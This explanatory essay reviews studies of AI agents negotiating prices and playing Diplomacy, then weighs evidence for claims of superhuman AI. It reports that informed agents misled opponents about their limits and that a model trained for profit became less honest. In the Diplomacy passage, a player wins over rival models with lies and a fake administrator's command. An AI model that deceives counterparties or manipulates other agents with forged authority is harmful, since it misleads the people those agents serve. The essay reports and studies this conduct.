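Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that weaker agents lost more as sellers than as buyers. Their agents bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. Against the strong model DeepSeek-R1, weaker sellers got 7 to 14 percent less than R1 did when it sold to itself, while weaker buyers paid only 1 to 2 percent more than R1 did. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Both sides knew the retail price, and even R1 got an average discount of only 6 percent when buying from itself, so a weak buyer who simply paid the retail price couldn't lose much, while sellers had no such protection. The 7 to 14 percent is a share of the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger.

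The stronger model doesn't always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When two models came from the same company, the stronger one tended to get more. Swapping which model was the seller changed the split by about 17 percentage points. But when the best models of different companies met, Alibaba's highly capable Qwen kept only 27 percent of the gains as a seller, compared with 48 percent for Google's Gemini.

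Bargaining position mattered more than capability or company. Liang and Xu told each agent how quickly delay would reduce a deal's value to it. These differences in patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that their experimental design produced. The figure depends on how widely they varied patience, but it supports the view that a patient negotiator can do well against a cleverer one in a hurry. Capability did protect agents from blunders. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 percent and the strongest group in none.

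When two models bargain, it is hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 13 models bargain over a price with the same simulated opponent. If a seller would accept as little as $100 and a buyer would pay up to $200, they are bargaining over a surplus of $100. In cases where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 69 percent of the surplus, GPT-4o-mini took 19 percent, and the other eleven models took between 52 and 69 percent. A simple rule that moved each offer 30 percent of the way from its last offer to the worst price it could accept took 39 percent, about twice GPT-4o-mini's share.

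Because Zhang and colleagues wrote the opponent's program, they could also calculate the best way to play against it. Opus 4.6 scored about 76 percent as much as this ideal strategy, so even the best models could have done better. Newer models have since overtaken them and may come closer to the ideal.

Knowing more than the opponent didn't help in an experiment reported in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). Five models each bargained against copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and soap. Sometimes both sides knew the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay, and sometimes only one side did. According to game theory, the better-informed side should get most of the gains, but it got less than half with every model. For example, when only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got 70 percent of the gains with Claude Sonnet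 4.6.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side gave way. The informed agents often said misleading things about their own limits, but this didn't win them better prices. When the researchers trained a small model to earn more, it got better deals and became less honest.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives a possible reason why knowledge helped so little. Its agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but didn't use this to trade one concession for another. An agent can therefore understand its opponent better than the opponent understands it and still gain nothing. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a similar failure. Its models opened with much the same prices whether their bargaining position was strong or weak.

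### Talking and fighting in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before each move and are free to break their promises. Meta's program Cicero reached human level in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, and much less to better communication.

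Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models at Diplomacy. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, and its score depended on how long it survived, how many centres it held and how early it won. Larger models generally scored higher, and scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. General ability therefore helps at Diplomacy, but it leaves much of the difference between models unexplained.

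Talking may have reduced the best model's lead. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 when the players couldn't talk, but only 0.65 more when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 kept such good relations with its neighbours that it became less likely to take their territory. With 20 games per model, the change could also be due to chance.

In another experiment, one player tried to win over opponents who all regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the other models to obey worked about as often as the best of these methods and changed their attitude more than twice as much. The opponents were all copies of one small model, so the result is little evidence of how stronger models would respond. But the fake command is a clear case of a player winning with an option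 that isn't in the rules of Diplomacy.

People's negotiating style is modestly correlated with their success. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, looked for eight tactics, such as building rapport and discussing moves, in the messages of human players. All eight correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year, but the strongest correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Success could also lead to more use of these tactics, because players who are doing well may have more allies to talk to.

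### Buying a used car

Suppose a seller asks $16,000 for a used car and the buyer hopes to pay $13,000. *ACE* (2024), a system that coaches people in negotiation, uses these prices in an example and advises the buyer to open below $10,000, so that the midpoint between the two opening prices falls below the buyer's target. Suppose also that the seller would accept $12,000 and the buyer would pay up to $15,000, though neither knows the other's limit. They are then bargaining over a surplus of $3,000. Finally, suppose the seller is a dealer and a much better negotiator than the buyer.

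The buyer can't play perfectly but can limit the damage. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $15,000 can't do worse on price than walking away. If another dealer offers a similar car for $13,500, the buyer has no reason to pay more than that. This halves the surplus to $1,500, which reduces how much the dealer can gain through skill.

Luck matters a lot to the buyer, who makes only one purchase. Another customer may walk in with cash, or the dealer may need one more sale this month, so the buyer can't tell from one deal who bargained better. The dealer sells hundreds of cars, so good and bad luck largely cancel out and a small advantage on each sale adds up.

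*TERMS-Bench* gives a rough idea of how much negotiating skill is worth. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models took between 52 and 69 percent of the surplus, a difference of about $500 on a surplus of $3,000. A negotiator as poor as GPT-4o-mini would lose another $1,000 or so on average, partly because it would often fail to close a deal. The buyer also has reason to keep quiet about money. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, some buyers who revealed a generous budget ended up paying more than the list price because the seller raised the price to match.

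Neither side can predict whether the car will break down in three years, but the dealer may know that the gearbox is already slipping. That is private information about the car itself, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues kept price limits secret, so their surprising result should not reassure the buyer. A mechanic chosen by the buyer can remove much of this advantage in an hour.

The buyer has most to lose on the last question, about options the other side never considered. The dealer can lower the price and recover the money through a loan, a warranty or a low offer for the buyer's old car. If the buyer borrows $13,000 over five years, an interest rate of 10 percent instead of 7 percent adds about $1,130 to the total cost, more than twice the $500 at stake between a good and a moderate negotiator. A buyer who arrives with a bank loan, a mechanic's report and a written offer from another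 dealer makes the domain much narrower. Even a far smarter dealer will then probably gain no more than a few hundred dollars.

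## Judging claims that a system is far beyond human intelligence

Some claims about AI describe abilities beyond any range of skill that people have seen before. Ordinary tests stop working at that level, because IQ scales and benchmarks can only measure ability up to a limit. Tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI.

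Human judges may reach a limit too in how well they can compare strong systems. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, which rates models by people's votes between two answers. A 22-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time. The ratings would look the same whether the models were almost equally good or voters couldn't tell which of two excellent answers was better.

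### Checking a result nobody could have produced

To check a claim of superhuman ability, a tester needs tasks where people can recognise success without being able to achieve it. Chess is suitable because the rules determine who won, and mathematics is suitable when a computer can check every step of a proof.

People can misread an AI system's results. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the announcement relied on a website that listed the problems as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, which was useful but not superhuman mathematics.

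A tester therefore has to find out whether anyone had already solved the problem, whether the check covered the exact claim, and how much people helped the system. These findings don't establish how far the ability extends beyond that one problem.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). He describes three forms it could take, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group.

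A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. To identify one, a tester would give people and the system the same work, check that the results were equally good, and compare the times. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) doubts that speed adds much, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do all the same things in ten times as long. That is true when there is no deadline. But a person would need a thousand years to match one year's work by a mind a thousand times as fast, and in a contest the slower side may lose before it has finished thinking.

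A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. The right test is to add members without improving any of them and see whether the results keep getting better. The gain from adding members depends largely on whether the work can be divided. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times as quickly, but ten ordinary people searching together would be only a little faster than one.

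One member of the reading group counted important advances in science and technology from 1800 to 2000. Advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, about as much as the number of scientists probably grew, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The member blamed poor organisation, while others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, a million AI researchers might produce far less than a million times as much as one.

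A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they can do. This is the hardest form of superintelligence to demonstrate, because any particular success might be due to speed or the number of copies running. It would be good evidence if a few copies of the system, using a modest amount of computing, solved a problem that many able people had long failed to solve. The evidence would be stronger if experts couldn't follow the solution after years of study.

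Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. The distinction matters more for judging what a piece of evidence shows today.

### The argument from chimpanzees

The best evidence that a very large gap is possible comes from animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of AI. Humans are far ahead of chimpanzees, even though animal minds also differ in many ways. An AI could likewise have weaknesses and still be far ahead of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more hardware doesn't always produce more of it, and that it doesn't always bring power.

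Some people see no reason for AI progress to stop near the human level, since machines lack some of the limits of biological brains. *Superintelligence 5* gives examples: electronic components can be about ten million times as fast as neurons, a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and programmers can copy and edit a program.

This argument shows only that such a gap could open, but that is enough to answer the objection that nobody can be far ahead because intelligence has many dimensions. Humans don't outperform chimpanzees on every conceivable task, and testers have often treated apes unfairly. But both species need food, safety and territory, and when they compete, humans nearly always win and even decide how much forest the chimpanzees keep.

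In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder with mice near the bottom and geniuses near the top. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He says a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

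Kelly's examples show that humans don't outperform squirrels on every task, but not that an overall comparison is meaningless, since a person who needed to find thousands of acorns could draw a map. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence. Chess provides some, at least for one ability. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the highest human rating ever as 2,882 and the best program's as 3,558. The ratings come from different lists, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the program is clearly ahead.

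Kelly also argues that an all-purpose mind can't beat specialised ones, because engineers can never optimise everything at once. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles offer a rough test of this claim. Faisal reports that the best system in the 2026 competition, where entrants build systems for the puzzles, scored 91.25 percent. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, has scored 95.8 percent. The conditions differed, and the winning systems can run offline, but being general doesn't seem to have lowered GPT-6.2's score much.

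Davis's objections are harder to answer. He says that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number, even writing differential equations for it, and that the forecast of a quick rise from human to superhuman level depends on this. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made, such as that intelligence can be infinite. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a single number because they claim only that a gap could open, but predicting how fast it will open requires some way of measuring it.

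Davis also points out that brains grew enormously before humans appeared, without giving any species power comparable to ours. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. The chimpanzee argument is weak in this respect because it relies on the one increase in intelligence that changed the world and leaves out many that didn't.

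Another reply is that people owe their lead over chimpanzees mostly to culture and large populations. A person left alone in a forest, without tools or training, might live no better than a chimpanzee. Experiments by Herrmann and colleagues fit this view. Small children did about as well as chimpanzees on physical tasks but much better on tasks that tested learning from others. If the reply is right, a single human mind is less far ahead of a chimpanzee's than achievements like the moon landings suggest.

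Bostrom answers that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills no other animal has. This is good evidence against the number of people as the main explanation, but weaker evidence against culture, because a small band also inherits what its ancestors learned. Inheriting so much itself takes a mental ability that chimpanzees mostly lack. The culture reply is also less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because language models start with much of human culture in their training data, and developers can copy what one model has learned into millions of others. One isolated machine might not get far, but there is no reason to expect AI systems to be isolated.

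### How far apart are the village idiot and Einstein?

If the range of human intelligence is narrow, people would get little warning, because little time would pass between AI that seems dull and AI that outdoes everyone. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and a long empty stretch to the right. It puts Einstein and the village idiot close together because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement. Yudkowsky says a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said Einstein should be far off to the right.

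AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to cross the human range. These figures come from its chess study, its list of similar studies and *The range of human intelligence*.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur | World class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
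| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner | Strong professional | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess computers' ratings rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year, and then by about 47 points a year until 2020. The early ratings are rough, but progress apparently did not jump as computers crossed the human range or stop when they reached the top of it.

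Progress can look much faster over a shorter period. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that twenty years before Go programs beat the world's best players, they were still losing to children, even with a large head start. They went from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion in six months.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* suggests that people with such similar brains differ so much in intelligence because of harmful mutations, which arise in every generation. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it work worse, but that doesn't make the machine easy to improve. In the same way, people could vary widely even if building a slightly better brain were extremely hard. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones. AI Impacts therefore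 rejects the inference that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly because human brains are similar. Davis had earlier accepted that Einstein and the village idiot are close compared with a man and a mouse. But he did not accept that engineers would get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's quickly, since we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people share.

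Yudkowsky's diagram shows distances between brain designs, while AI Impacts counts years of development, so both could be right. The number of years also depends on money and hardware, which makes it a poor measure of intelligence. Chess programs crossed the human range between 1957 and 2006. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, it grew more than 20 million times over that period. AI Impacts warns that most of its examples are board games and that self-improving AI might progress much faster.

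Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. In mathematics, though, AI passed through the top of that range in only 13 months, from the mistaken announcement about the Erdős problems to a proof of the most famous open problem in the subject. That is far longer than a few days, but much shorter than the decades AI took in chess.

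### Proofs and puzzle games in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with an internal version of Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

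The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes the main checks on a superhuman claim unusually well. Nobody had an accepted proof before. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's mathematical library. Other programs then checked the proof, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

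The main complication is that Claude had human help. Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. The proof is therefore joint work, although Claude seems to have done much of the hardest part.

It is less clear whether the proof shows a difference in quality. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands it, but its length could explain that. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 19 months. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If his draft is correct, an unaided person can prove the Riemann hypothesis too.

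Other results make a fluke unlikely. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

Yet that same model at first did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. In the game cd82, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks with its developer's settings, so anyone who had used these games in the spring as proof that AI was far below human level would have had to withdraw the claim.

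Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such uneven abilities "strange intelligence". They warn against treating one bizarre failure as proof that a system is stupid, just as nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people are stupid. They are equally wary of inferring broad ability from one high score.

They list interpreting everyday scenes reliably and doing skilled work with the hands as two weaknesses that a proof in Lean doesn't test. Long, messy office work may be a third, since the internal company figures Naam used implied that AI was reliable only on tasks lasting minutes. Yudkowsky regards AI solving the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI takes that possibility seriously but also describes another, in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

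### Problems without an answer key

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* suggests why AI might be so uneven. It separates "objective" intelligence, which solves problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, from "subjective" intelligence, which deals with vague questions such as how to live a good life. Tests measure only the first kind. On this view, psychologists keep finding a general factor because they keep testing the same kind of problem.

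The essay's main evidence is AI prose, which it describes as grammatical and lifeless, citing three other writers who agree. Developers can train a model against a proof checker millions of times, but they have no comparable check for writing because nobody can specify exactly what makes a paragraph dull.

This is a plausible account of why mathematics came first. The evidence about writing is weaker, because all four judges are professional writers and the essay describes no test in which readers compared passages without knowing who wrote them. The claim that the two kinds of intelligence "have nothing to do with each other" is also too strong. In people, the general factor predicts job performance and health, both of which depend on handling many problems with no answer key. Machines may differ, but finding out would require testing them on such problems.

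### What "smarter than humans" would have to mean

One task that people do better is enough to refute a claim of dominance, and skilled manual work is probably such a task today. The claim is true if it covers only a short list of tasks, such as chess, checkers and Go in normal play. Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains" is slightly less demanding than dominance, but the evidence doesn't show that any system meets it.

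An average score across tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any weighting there is another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. This is less of a problem when one side leads on most tasks. Suppose an AI beats people by 20 points on 90 tasks and loses by 40 points on the other ten. With equal weights, the AI leads by 14 points, and people lead only if those ten tasks carry more than a third of the total weight. For written work with checkable answers, almost any reasonable weighting now puts the best models above a typical person. If the list of tasks covers all the work people do, including nursing, plumbing and raising children, there aren't enough measurements to tell which is ahead.

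Contests give the clearest results, and machines win easily at board games. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was also a kind of contest, since mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years. If Masullo's draft holds up, that contest was close. None of these results shows a lead as large as the one humans have over chimpanzees. A system with that lead would keep winning even when people chose the contest, wrote the rules and took a big head start. People can still choose contests they would win, though the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are no longer the safe choice they would have been in March.
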